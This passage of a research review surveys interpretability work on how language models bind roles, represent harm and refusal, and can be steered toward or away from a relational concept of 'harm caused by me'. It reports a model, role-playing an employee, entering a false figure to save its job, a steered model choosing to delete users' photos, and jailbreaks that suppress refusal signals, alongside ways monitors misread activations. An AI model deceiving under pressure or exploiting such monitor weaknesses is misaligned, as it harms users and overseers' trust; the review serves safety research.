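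The scores of 0.59–0.64 are less bad than they look, because the models process text from left to right. In both "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", a model has processed only "The doctor" when it reaches "doctor", so its activations there are identical and no probe can do better than chance. If the other constructions work similarly, a probe can only guess on half the sentences, and the highest possible score is 0.75. The observed scores would then correspond to about 69–79% accuracy on the sentences where the target comes second.

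Overfitting may also have lowered the scores. In Qwen, the probe for the random subspace reached 0.71 on new pairs, while the one for the whole activation, which contains that subspace, reached only 0.59. A probe with thousands of dimensions and only two pairs to learn from can easily pick up details about teachers and students. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that there is a general role direction at the target's token. The results suggest such a direction, but three pairs are too few to show how general it is.

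At the end of the sentence, transfer to new pairs was worse than chance, at 0.28 for the whole activation and 0.32 for the J-space. The researchers attribute this to how they set up the probes, since it happened with every source, including those that had worked almost perfectly on known pairs.

One possible reason is that the labels at this token don't have a consistent meaning. "Agent" means that the target is the agent, but nothing in the activation at the full stop identifies which of the two people is the target. A probe may learn that "agent" means the doctor rather than the nurse, and the teacher rather than the student, but this doesn't determine whether the driver or the passenger is the target in the third pair.

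A probe can even be wrong every time on a pair it wasn't trained on. Suppose there are three pairs of people, each with its own direction for who is the agent, and the directions are 120 degrees apart. A probe that fits any two will point exactly away from the third, so it will always give the wrong answer for that pair. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against a general role, but they show a clear risk for anyone building a monitor, because a readout at the same token can be 98% accurate for familiar people and systematically wrong for new ones.

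### Pushing and removing

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to steer the roles. To find a role direction, they averaged the gradient of the model's preference for "doctor" rather than the other person. The gradient is the direction in which a small change increases that preference most. In Gemma-3-12B, adding the role direction raised the preference by 0.94 and subtracting it lowered the preference by 0.99, while a random direction had almost no effect.

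A push can change the model's answer without changing the roles it assigns. In the group of sentences above, the average preference for "doctor" is 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. A push that adds 1 to the preference in every sentence makes the model more likely to answer "doctor" but leaves the gap unchanged. A push that made the model treat the doctor more like an agent should raise the preference more in sentences where the doctor is the patient, which would reduce the gap.

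At the strongest setting in Gemma-3-27B-IT, the push moved the preference by about 1.26 but changed the gap by only 0.18, and with the wrong sign. Pushing along the direction for someone not in the sentence, such as a chef, changed the gap by 0.22. The other two models gave similar results, and in Qwen the push didn't even steer the answer consistently.

This is weak evidence that the workspace lacks roles, because the editing method failed a basic check. The researchers swapped the J-lens directions for two people, such as the doctor and the nurse, which should have made the model name the other person. The swap changed the probability of that name by less than half a percentage point in all three models, when the researchers had required at least five points. The edit may have been too small, since it changed one token in one layer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues made their swaps at every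 token and often across many layers.

The researchers may also have found a direction for saying "doctor" instead of one for being the agent, because averaging the gradient of a preference for that word is close to the recipe for its J-lens direction. This would explain why the direction affected the answers but not the gap. They suggest that future work use a better check, which is to copy in the activation from the sentence with reversed roles and measure the effect.

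Removing J-space content had a clearer effect. When Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at the target's token in Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on questions about roles fell from 99% to 74%. The model still correctly answered 92% of questions about which person matched a professional description, and removing ten random directions did almost no damage. Removing the ten most active J-lens directions at the end of the sentence instead had no effect.

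The effect also appeared with the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens from Blank, Bhatia and Nanda's *R-lens* (2026). It calculates the Jacobian so that fewer errors build up, which gives clearer results in early layers. Blank and colleagues present it as a direct replacement that is otherwise identical to the J-lens, although Dawlah and colleagues describe it in one place as organising directions by relation. The R-lens therefore gives no more information than the J-lens about who did what.

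Qwen showed no such damage. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on role questions fell from 88% to 74%, but performance on the comparison questions also fell, and the two tasks were not equally easy to begin with. The researchers therefore don't count this as damage specific to binding. The difference between the models could be due to size, instruction training or neither.

Removing the J-space component can damage roles that a probe can't find in it. When the target comes first, the text up to that token often doesn't determine its role, so in those cases the edit can't have removed the role itself. It may have removed something that later tokens need to attach a role to the right person. On this reading, the J-space supplies the fillers, and the binding happens in a part of the residual stream that the J-lens doesn't read.

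### Sentences instead of words

A tool that describes activations in sentences is a natural remedy, because a sentence can state who did what. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces natural language autoencoders, which do this with two language models. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

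Dawlah and colleagues did not test these autoencoders on role reversals, and list a comparison on Gemma-3-27B-IT as future work. Full sentences may not solve the problem, because the reward depends on how much the description helps to rebuild the activation, and reversing the roles may change the activation only a little. In the experiments by Denning and colleagues, a sentence was closer to its reversal than to its passive version. A description with the roles reversed might therefore get only slightly less reward.

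The first model could also guess the roles from the concepts. Given "doctor", "treat" and "patient", any competent writer would write that the doctor treats the patient. Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods of this kind can add details that the activation doesn't contain. Testing with reversed, unlikely sentences, such as "The patient treated the doctor", would show whether a description comes from the activation or from a guess.

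## Do models represent "harm to a human caused by me" as a unit?

Experiments on roles mostly use verbs such as "treat" and "save", where the sentence makes clear who did what. Harm is often less explicit. "I gave her the tablets and she died" leaves open whether I harmed her, because that depends on what killed her and on what would have happened without the tablets. So before testing for a representation of harm, we need to know what a model would have to represent.

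### What counts as causing harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn a common philosophical account of harm into a formula. An action harms someone if that person would have been better off had the agent done something else. The "something else" is a *default action*, such as giving a placebo. If U measures how well off the person is, the harm is the expected value of

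max(0, U after the default action − U after the actual action)

where both terms concern the same person in the same circumstances. Because the formula replaces negative values with zero, benefits to some people can't cancel harm to others.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

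| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80% | 80% |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0% | 10% |

The last row shows the expected harm if a recovery counts as 1 and a death as 0. Half of the 20% whom treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it. Recovery rates alone can't reveal this difference, so it's also necessary to know how the treatments work.

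*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case in which the simple comparison fails. Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before his body is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. He would have died without the heart attack anyway, so on the simple comparison the heart attack did him no harm. This is a case of *pre-emption*, where one cause produces a result before another cause can produce the same result.

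They write the case as three equations, where H is the heart attack and C is the cannonball's impact:

- S = H (a heart attack stops his heart)
- K = C and not S (the cannonball kills him only if his heart is still beating)
- D = S or K (he dies if either happens)

If we remove the heart attack, K becomes true and he still dies. But their definition of causation lets us hold some variables at their actual values while we change the suspected cause. The cannonball did not kill him, so we can keep K false. Removing the heart attack then saves him, so the heart attack counts as a cause of his death. Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a more complicated version of their own measure, which follows particular causal paths.

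Beckers and colleagues propose that an event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is both worse than an alternative and below a default level of well-being. The default separates harm from failing to help. For example, a waiter who gets no tip is worse off than with one, but whether the diner has harmed the waiter depends on whether the waiter could expect a tip, as in the United States. People can disagree about what the default should be, but the definition makes that disagreement explicit.

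Beckers and colleagues also explain why they prefer a default level to a default action. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula compares the action with itself and gives zero harm.

The same problems arise for a language model. Suppose the user in the earlier wrong-dose case would otherwise have found the same dose on a website. The model didn't cause the harm according to the simple comparison, but it did according to the causal definition. A model could have a rough concept of harm that ignores such cases, as many people probably do. But "harm caused by me" still involves a comparison with something that didn't happen, which the text may not mention. If an activation represents the result of that comparison, the model must have computed it.

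### Which "me"?

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) lists several things that "me" could refer to in a language model: the network itself, the assistant character it usually plays, any other character a conversation assigns to it, and whoever speaks next. In an ordinary chat, these all coincide.

But the speaker in a model's output can easily differ from the network that produces it. If a user asks for a scene in which a poisoner confesses, the model may write "I put it in his tea". The "I" is the poisoner, although the network produced the words, and the poisoning is fictional. When an AI agent deletes a customer's records with a tool call (a command that the software around the model carries out), the network's output causes real harm, whichever character is speaking.

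Safety usually concerns harm that the system itself does. But training on text is more likely to teach a model to track the current speaker, because the meaning of "I" changes with every turn of a conversation, much as the meanings of "mine" and "yours" did for the Othello network. Only a test on role-play or on the user's turn could distinguish a feature for harm by the current speaker from one for harm by the assistant.

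### Moral directions

Many recent studies look for moral concepts inside models. They often use Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care (which harming someone violates), fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found a direction for each of the first five foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each direction came from contrasting scenarios about that foundation with scenarios about the others or about breaches of social convention. The directions separated Reddit posts in ways consistent with human labels, and adding them shifted the models' moral judgements as expected.

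Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a probe for each of the six moral foundations on small OLMo models. The probe directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. They are therefore distinct but share a component, which might be moral or might only reflect that the sentences are emotionally charged.

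That study also tested a kind of composition, using 300 dilemmas that each put two foundations in conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. Probes detected such dilemmas with 94% accuracy. The directions for the two foundations explained 2.7 times as much of each dilemma's direction as those for mismatched foundations did, but most of it remained unexplained. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the rest to the conflict itself, but some of it may be noise, since each probe had 2,049 parameters and was trained on at most 40 texts.

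Even if the fit had been perfect, adding care and authority would not distinguish a nurse who breaks a rule to relieve pain from one who causes pain by obeying a rule. The care direction by itself separates texts about hurting people from other texts, but the way researchers construct it doesn't require it to encode who hurt whom either.

### Moral content, judgement or the word "morally"?

A direction or attention head that affects moral answers may not be specific to morality. In a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", it could be responding to the moral content, to the fact that the prompt calls for a judgement, or to the word "morally". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) separated these possibilities in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

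The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few tokens, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. Some pairs differ morally, some differ by another standard such as prudence or manners, and some differ only in how good a thing or situation is. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed. The researchers showed each pair with and without the word "morally".

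The ten attention heads that most affected moral answers in each model mattered about as much for the other standards. With the word "morally", their share of the total effect of all heads was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about prudence, manners and so on (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. The heads also matter outside these phrases. On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, removing them cut the difference between the model's verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37–39%, while removing ten random heads cut it by 1–3%.

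A follow-up more relevant to "harm caused by me" used 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question. Without the word "morally", the heads accounted for the same share of the effect as on pairs about conduct. With it, their share was halfway between their shares for pairs about conduct and pairs about things. So these heads are involved both when someone does harm and when someone merely suffers it. Their outputs could still differ between the two cases, but finding a "moral" head doesn't show that the model is judging an agent.

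The SAE features that Liga and colleagues found mostly detected the words "morally" and "ethically". The models do represent which standard applies. When asked what a phrase is a matter of, they gave the annotators' answer the highest probability 81–92% of the time. But removing the direction for moral words at one layer weakened moral preferences by only 2–11% in seven of the eight models tested.

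In one behavioural result, the models often gave more weight to a harm to others than to the same harm to oneself. This result does depend on a relation, because a model has to take some account of whether the agent and the victim are the same person.

### Harmful requests and refusals

Harm in a user's request differs from harm in a story, and assistants learn to refuse requests that could lead to harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model represents the harm separately from its decision to refuse.

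In the study, harmful requests formed a cluster in the activations at the last token of the user's instruction, whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn, requests clustered by whether the model refused.

Adding either a harmfulness direction from the first token or a refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, Zhao and colleagues added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to the prompt and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

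The first result is stronger than the second. In the comments on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the study, one of the researchers explains that the refusal direction mostly seems to elicit refusal words, such as "No", directly. It might therefore favour "No" even if it also made the request seem somewhat more harmful. This explanation doesn't fit the harmfulness direction, which makes the model refuse in one setting and say "Certainly" in the other.

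This separation is useful for monitoring because some jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) suppress the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. In Qwen2, a detector using the harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built for this purpose.

However, the harmfulness of a request is different from harm caused by the model, because the model has not yet written anything at the end of the instruction. "What is the right dose for a child?" is a harmless request, and any harm from a dangerously wrong answer would come from the model. A request for help with a poisoning is harmful even if the model refuses and nobody gets hurt. The direction also varies between kinds of risk, so it may not represent a single concept of harm.

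Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested what refusal depends on by copying increasingly large parts of OLMo-3's moral representation between requests in 42 matched pairs. Copying more changed the model's moral judgement more, but the effect on refusal levelled off once the copied part included a single harm direction. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral representation. In OLMo-3, the part of refusal that comes from the moral representation appears to need only one concept, with no sign of a relation between an agent and a victim. Other models differ, and Llama's refusals seem to depend on broader moral content.

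### Harm to me and harm to you

Tagliabue and colleagues come closest to studying a relation that involves the model, but in their work the model is the victim. They looked for a direction for pain in 25 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters by contrasting sentences about physical, emotional, social and other kinds of pain with controls such as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. They define pain broadly and leave open whether any model feels anything.

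They then used 420 short conversations. In some, the user insults the model, repeatedly rejects its work or threatens to shut it down. In others, the user is injured, grieving or in crisis. The rest are neutral. The researchers read the activations just before the model replies. The table gives average readings in standard deviations from the mean of all 420 conversations. It also includes readings for 60 kind messages that they added as a control.

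| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| The user suffers | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |
| Kind messages to the model | −0.03 | −0.65 | −0.58 |

Pain readings were higher for harm to the model than for the user's suffering in all 25 models. Fear and negative emotion readings were higher for the user's suffering, so the models did detect the user's distress. Users' physical pain, such as a broken arm, gave the lowest pain reading of the 21 categories, at −1.43.

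The kind messages test whether grammar explains the result, since insults to the model say "you" while users describe their own suffering as "I". If grammar were the explanation, praise and compassion addressed to "you" should score as high as insults. They scored 0.32 above neutral text, compared with 0.78 for harm, so up to two-fifths of the rise for harm may come from the user talking to the model about itself.

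In another control, the user directs the same words at themselves, so that "You're an idiot" becomes "I'm an idiot". Readings for insults fell from +0.58 to +0.12, a drop of about half their rise above neutral text, so the words alone can't explain the readings. Pain directions built from fixed word vectors, which ignore context, also did not reproduce the gap between readings for harm to the model and for the user's suffering. That gap was 1.03 in the language models and between −0.44 and +0.30 with four sets of word vectors.

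The remaining question is who "the model" is. Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the assistant says every line and the user is about to reply. The readings were almost the same: +0.46 for harm to the user, −0.52 for the assistant's suffering and −0.48 for neutral text. It also made little difference whether the party about to reply was Claude, Marie Curie or a talking teapot. When the researchers presented each message as a line between two characters in a book, the raw gap shrank to about a fifth of its size, but the differences between conversations also shrank by about half.

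The simplest explanation is that the direction marks harm to whoever is about to reply, or to whoever the last message addressed. Tagliabue and colleagues consider this consistent with their results but not established, because a model told that it is a teapot may not represent itself as one. Harms that only an AI could suffer, such as being shut down, scored slightly lower for the human, animal and object characters. This would be expected if the direction were related to being an AI, but the difference was only about 0.09.

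The experiment only imperfectly separates harm to the model from harm to the user. Harm to the model happens in the conversation, while the user describes their own suffering, so the direction may partly encode whether the harm is happening now. The model is also never clearly the cause of the harm. The closest category, accusations that the model has done something immoral, has an average reading of +0.48. But an accusation is also an attack on the model, so a high reading could mean "I did harm", "someone is attacking me" or both.

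The direction also fails the test of selective control. Tagliabue and colleagues added it to a version of Qwen 2.5 32B that they had fine-tuned to stop it from denying that it has internal states, then had the model choose between two buttons. It chose to delete the user's photos rather than the user's spam folder 94% of the time, compared with 19% for a random direction and 0% without steering. It chose to delete its own weights rather than turn on a lamp 88% of the time. When the researchers asked which button was better and which was worse, it often named the harmful one both times, so these choices don't show that it wanted to do harm. Still, a unit for "harm to me" should not affect harm to users in this way. Without steering, the model never chose to delete the photos in conversations where users insulted it, even though the direction is active in such conversations.

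### Who acts, who suffers, what happens and why

A test of "harm to a human caused by me" has to vary the agent, the patient, the outcome and the causal link independently. No study seems to have done this while looking at activations, though several vary one of the four.

*CORDA* (2026), a benchmark for moral reasoning, varies whether an agent causes harm or allows it. Nine of the ten models tested behaved most consistently with a rule that puts avoiding direct harm above minimising total harm. For example, models let five patients die rather than kill a healthy person for organs. The distinction between causing and allowing harm therefore affects what models say, but the results don't show how models represent it. *CORDA* attributes the behaviour to models having learned which answers safety training penalises.

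Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, vary whether an action's side effect is good or bad. In one bad case, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring either way. People tend to call bad side effects more intentional than good ones, and so did fine-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The bias was much weaker before fine-tuning, and replacing a single layer's activations with those from the original model removed it. A readout for "the agent did this on purpose" could therefore partly be a readout for "this is bad", and separating the two requires an experiment that varies both the agent's intention and the outcome.

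*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) varies the agent by either telling the model "You are Dana" or giving it the same facts about Dana in the third person. In one scenario, Dana must report a hospital's average waiting time, and a better figure would save her job. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but as Dana it entered a false one in 20 of 32 runs. It acted against its own judgement in about a fifth of the scenarios used for this test. However, the change of person wasn't the only difference, because the model could reason before judging Dana but had to act with a single letter. The study measured only the model's behaviour, not its internal representations.

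A fully crossed experiment could use short texts such as this one:

"The assistant installed an update, and a backup ran overnight. By morning, the engineer had lost a year of work because of the update."

The texts would vary in four ways: who installed the update (the assistant or the engineer), whose work changed (the assistant's or the engineer's), whether that work was lost or regained, and whether the update or the backup was the reason. This gives 16 texts, and only the one above describes harm that the assistant caused to a human. Half of the copies should put the outcome first, so that the agent isn't always mentioned first.

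We compare three hypotheses. If the model has a single feature for the relation, that feature is active only for this text. If it binds parts to roles, it has features for "assistant as installer", "engineer as the one affected", "loss" and "update as cause". If it has an unbound collection of features, they indicate only that the text mentions an assistant, an engineer, a loss and an update. The table shows the sum of the relevant features, each with strength 1.

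| Text | Single feature | Bound parts | Unbound collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's update costs the engineer a year of work | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| The engineer's update costs the assistant a year of work | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The assistant installs the update, but the backup costs the engineer the work | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| The assistant's update restores the engineer's work | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The assistant's update costs the assistant its own work | 0 | 3 | 3 |

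The unbound collection can't separate the first three texts, but a linear probe on the bound parts, with a threshold of 3.5, accepts the first text and rejects the other 15. So even a perfect probe would not show that the model has a single feature for "harm to a human caused by me".

To tell these two hypotheses apart, let h₀ be the activation when none of the four conditions holds, and h₁ to h₄ the activations when exactly one of them holds. If the model simply adds up bound parts, the activation for the first text should be

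h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ − 3h₀

A dedicated feature would leave a remainder that the separate parts of the event don't explain, and its direction would be the same for new victims and new kinds of harm. But if the model multiplies the parts of an event together, as in Smolensky's scheme, every combination will also leave a remainder. Researchers would therefore need a second set of 16 texts, with a manager in place of the assistant. A remainder in both sets would suggest a general way of binding, while one that appears only for the assistant would suggest a dedicated feature, or perhaps reflect how unexpected it is for an assistant to do damage.

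If a single feature represents the whole combination, removing it should change the model's answers about only one text. Removing an "assistant as installer" feature should affect the eight texts in which the assistant installs the update, and removing a plain "assistant" feature should affect all 12 texts that mention the assistant.

The model might also bind the parts only when a task requires it. Researchers could check this by reading the activations at the end of the text and again after a question such as "Who caused the loss?". It seems unlikely that the model leaves agents and patients entirely unbound, since probes can already decode who treated whom at the end of a sentence, but there is no comparable evidence for the causal link.

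Researchers could test which "me" a feature stands for by presenting the same events as a story about an assistant, as role-play in which the model speaks as a pirate who installed the update, and as a log in which the model's own tool call installed it. A feature for the current speaker should be active for the pirate, and a feature for the assistant character should be active for the story. A feature for the network itself is harder to isolate, because the model's activations will be the same on two logs with identical tokens, even if another model produced one of them. Such a feature could track the model's own actions only through labels or some trace of the model's style in the text.

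A last group of texts could add that the engineer's disk was about to fail anyway. The update then did no harm under the simple comparison, but it still caused harm under the causal definition. If the reading for "harm caused by me" drops sharply in these texts, the model is tracking what difference its action made rather than whether its action was the cause.

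## Can a relational concept be steered or made a constraint?

Suppose researchers ran the tests in the previous section and found that a model represents harm it causes to a human. They could use that representation by changing the model's activations as it runs or by building a limit into the model itself. Either change would have to pass the test of selective control.

### Adding a vector, and deciding when to add it

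The standard way to make a model refuse requests, according to *AlphaSteer* (2025), is to steer it with the difference between its average activations on prompts that it refuses and on prompts that it answers. This difference is a refusal vector r, which researchers add at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + λr

Steering with a refusal vector adds the same vector, scaled by a strength λ, to every activation, so the model becomes more likely to refuse to give a recipe for soup as well as one for poison. Combining vectors doesn't make steering more selective. Subtracting the directions for "me", "harm" and "human" is the same edit whether we want to suppress "I harm a human" or "a human harms me".

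In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) add the refusal vector only when an activation is similar enough to a second vector, the *condition vector*. They made a condition vector for harmful prompts in general by contrasting 4,050 harmful prompts from 45 categories with harmless instructions. The table shows the share of new prompts that three of their models refused.

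| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

One can combine conditions into rules, such as "if the prompt is about hate speech or asks for a legal opinion, refuse". Reversing a condition's comparison negates the condition, which can make a model refuse everything except questions about health. Restricting a model to one category this way worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because prompts about hate speech are less like the prompts in the other categories.

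All of these conditions are topics. To catch "I harm a human", the condition itself would have to depend on roles, and the researchers' score would need a small change for this. It is the cosine similarity between the activation h and its projection onto the condition vector c, which works out as

|h · c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

and ignores the sign of h · c. Suppose c is the difference between the activations for "I harm a human" and "a human harms me", and h · c is 1 for the first sentence and −1 for the second. Both sentences then get the same score if their activations are equally long. Keeping the sign would separate them.

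In the example of the assistant whose update makes an engineer lose a year of work, a threshold of 3.5 on the sum of the four bound parts separated that text from the other 15. The same rule could serve as a condition for steering.

Without a threshold, this can be impossible. *AlphaSteer* puts a null-space constraint on refusal steering, which means computing the added vector from the activation with a matrix M that gives zero for harmless prompts. Let h₀ again be the activation when none of the four conditions holds, and h₁ to h₄ the activations when exactly one holds. All five texts are permitted, so M has to give zero for each. But if the model simply adds up bound parts, the activation for the forbidden text is a weighted sum of these five, and

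M(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ − 3h₀) = 0

So this matrix can't steer the forbidden text either. It could do so only if the model's activation for the combination contained something that the separate parts don't.

Even if the condition were detected perfectly, developers would still have to decide what to do once it is met. The method of Lee, Padhi and colleagues adds the refusal vector at every later step. If the method were triggered when a model gave a user the wrong dose of a medicine, it might also stop the model from explaining what to do about an overdose.

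### AND keeps only what two concepts share

A *conceptor* is a matrix that preserves some directions in an activation and shrinks the others, so it can represent a concept that takes up more than one direction. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, computed conceptors for concepts such as sentiment and political leaning, each from activations on 200 sentences. If X contains one activation per row and R = XᵀX/200, the conceptor is

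C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and α controls how much gets through. C multiplies the activation by a number close to 1 along directions in which the sentences' activations are large, and by a number close to 0 along the rest.

Conceptors have their own versions of the logical operations:

NOT A = I − A

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

A OR B = NOT (NOT A AND NOT B)

If two conceptors have the same principal directions, we can work out AND separately for each direction. When A multiplies a direction by a and B multiplies it by b, A AND B multiplies it by

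1 / (1/a + 1/b − 1)

The table applies this to invented conceptors for "harm" and "human". Each has one direction of its own, and they share a third, which might stand for living things.

| Direction | Harm | Human | Harm AND human | Harm OR human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used by "harm" only | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| used by "human" only | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| used by both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

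AND almost erases the directions for "harm" and "human" and keeps the direction for living things, which both concepts share. Without that shared direction, almost nothing would remain, because AND finds directions that both concepts use rather than texts in which both concepts are present. A sentence about a harmed human has one component along "harm" and another along "human". OR preserves both components, but it also preserves either one when the other is absent.

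Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They measured the overlap between two concepts on a scale from 0 (all directions at right angles) to 1 (identical). The overlap was about 0.19 for political leaning and sentiment, and about 0.50 for views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights. They then gave Gemma-2-2B-IT 300 questions for each pair, each with one answer expressing both concepts, one expressing each concept alone, and one neutral.

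| Pair | Operation | Answer it should favour | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning, sentiment | AND | both | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Political leaning, sentiment | sentiment AND NOT political | sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Abortion, LGBTQ rights | AND | both | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Abortion, LGBTQ rights | abortion AND NOT LGBTQ | abortion only | 0.20 | 0.27 |

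These are the best settings for each method. For the first pair, AND also raised the probability of the purely political answer but didn't make the model choose the "both" answer more often. AND NOT was more selective for the second pair, where it lowered the probability of the answer about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22. The tests cover only two pairs of concepts and one small model.

Even an ideal AND, which responded exactly when "me", "harm" and "human" were all present, would respond to "a human harmed me". AND gives the same result whatever the order of its inputs, so it cannot represent who did the harm. Using conceptors for "me as agent" and "human as patient" would encode the roles, but if those directions are nearly at right angles, AND will again leave almost nothing. AND NOT cannot distinguish roles either, so "harm AND NOT me" would suppress the model as victim as well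 as culprit.

The researchers also trained each conceptor on both poles of its concept, so the one for political leaning covers left-wing and right-wing text. Gemma already leaned left, giving left-wing answers a probability of 0.64, and the conceptor amplified that leaning, raising the probability to 0.80. A conceptor for harm trained on both role orders might likewise strengthen whichever order the model already represented.

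### A joint target may not be the sum of its parts

*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the vector for a combination of two traits is a weighted sum of the vectors for each trait, as people often assume. It uses eight personality traits from Carl Jung's theory, such as exploring possibilities and checking logical consistency. The theory is controversial in psychology, and the paper uses it only as a source of labels.

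The researchers had models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and fill in a questionnaire as each one. For a single trait, they took the ten characters with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest, and subtracted the average activation of the second group from that of the first. For a pair of traits, they did the same with the sum of the two scores. This gives a joint vector u₁₂ that doesn't depend on the vectors for the separate traits, u₁ and u₂. They then looked for the weights that make

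w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

as close as possible to u₁₂, and measured the length of what was left over. The joint vector has length 1.

| Model | Matching traits | Unrelated traits | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.38 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

A remainder of 0.38 means the weighted sum accounts for about 86% of the joint vector's squared length (1 − 0.38²). Results varied widely between pairs, with remainders from 0.24 to 0.65 in Llama.

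Some of the remainder may be noise, since each vector comes from only 20 characters. Extracting the same joint vector twice, from different characters, would measure this noise, which the comparisons with unrelated traits and random vectors don't do. Zai and colleagues also didn't test whether the weighted sum steers a model as well as the joint vector does, so it's unclear whether the part the sum misses matters for behaviour. When Ma and colleagues steered Llama with many directions at once, the directions' separate effects predicted the combined effect poorly, which suggests that effects often don't simply add together.

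Being both inventive and logical involves no roles, so it should be one of the easier cases. For harm, the remainder would be the most interesting part, because if the vectors for "me", "harm" and "human" don't include roles, the remainder would have to contain most of what distinguishes "I harm a human" from "a human harms me". A steering vector made by adding up the concept vectors would leave that out.

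### When a vector for right answers favours wrong ones

A vector can have the right label and still push a model in the wrong direction. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many directions for "correct", "safe" or "unbiased" actually track how likely the model is to give an answer. They define an *answer basin* as all the continuations that lead to the same answer, and its mass as their total probability.

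In most training data, the model also finds the correct answers likely, so a direction for correctness is hard to distinguish from a direction for likelihood. To separate them, the researchers trained probes for correctness on two sets of accurately labeled answer pairs. The correct answer was the likelier one in the first set and the less likely one in the second. On the same test questions, probes trained on the first set chose correct answers more often than a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability. Probes trained on the second set did worse than this baseline. This happened in all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets.

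They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more likely one as the target. For Qwen2.5-7B, these probes still picked the right answer to 78% of the science questions in one benchmark, compared with 50% for the baseline.

Yu, Li and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B-PT by adding a vector equal to the average difference between activations for correct and wrong answers. They used questions about social bias and about safety. The vector favoured whichever answer was already more likely, even when that answer was wrong.

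Suppose a vector always multiplies the odds of the more likely answer by 1.65. A safe answer that starts at 70% rises to 79%, but one that starts at 30% falls to 21%. If the vector were tested only on questions where the safe answer was already more likely, it would appear to improve safety, even though it makes the model less safe on the questions where safety most needs improving.

The reversal in steering was found in one model on two datasets, with fixed lists of possible answers, so it isn't clear how common the effect is. But it suggests that researchers need to test any vector meant to prevent harm in cases where the model is initially more likely to do the harmful thing. For a relation, those cases should include reversed roles. Otherwise, a vector that makes a model say "the user was harmed" more often might only be strengthening the answer the model already favored.

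### Boundaries in activation space

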